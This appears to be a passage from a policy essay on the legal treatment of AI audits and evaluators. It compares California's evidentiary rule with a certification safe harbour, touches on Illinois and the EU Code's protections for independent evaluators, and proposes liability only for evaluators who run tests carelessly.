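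The final law is much weaker. An audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant to a lawsuit over harm, but not conclusive. A developer can present the audit as evidence of care, but the victim can point out what the auditor never examined. The audit could hurt the developer if it described the flaw and the developer did nothing about it. The agency has until 2028 to develop the state criteria, so no court can have applied this rule to a finished set.

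The main argument for a stronger safe harbour is that it would reward developers for buying audits that no law requires. It would also make the cost of lawsuits more predictable. But developers would lose less money from flaws that the auditor missed, so they would have less reason to look for those flaws themselves. In the free-riding example, a check costing 6 units would no longer be worthwhile for a developer that bore only half its expected loss. Developers would also have more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

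California's final rule seems better than a presumption based on certification while AI audits vary so much in quality. A court can give substantial weight to an audit that tested the relevant property and very little to one that relied on the developer's statements. The presumption might have treated both audits as equally good if both had led to a certificate. A safe harbour would be easier to justify once auditors had a measured record of finding deliberately planted flaws.

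Illinois offers no comparable protection. A developer there can defend a misleading statement about risk by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor's report might help show this, but no court has tested that because the audits haven't started.

### Legal protection for evaluators

Evaluators face legal risks from both developers and victims. A developer might sue over a critical report or cut off the evaluator's access. In the EU Code's rules on monitoring models after release, signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data or endanger public safety. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer normally can't use it to delay publication by more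 than 30 business days.

This protection is useful, but it is written for tests after release, so evaluators who test unreleased models would be wise to put similar terms in their contracts. A hacked company could also still sue, since it hasn't agreed to these terms.

Some evaluators might want protection from victims' lawsuits too. One large claim could close a small non-profit. Fear of such claims could also lead evaluators to avoid the most dangerous tests or write reports too cautious to be useful. But full immunity would leave victims without compensation and remove one of the few financial reasons for a contractor to test its own machines.

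The best compromise is probably to protect evaluators who publish honest findings or make a reasonable misjudgement about a model, but keep them liable for running tests carelessly. For example, an evaluator would be liable for leaving a model connected to the internet without checking, but not for underestimating its hacking skill after using sound methods, since that skill may be difficult to judge. Developers could require evaluators to carry insurance against careless mistakes and could pay part of the premium, which would probably cost developers far less than losing a competent evaluator.
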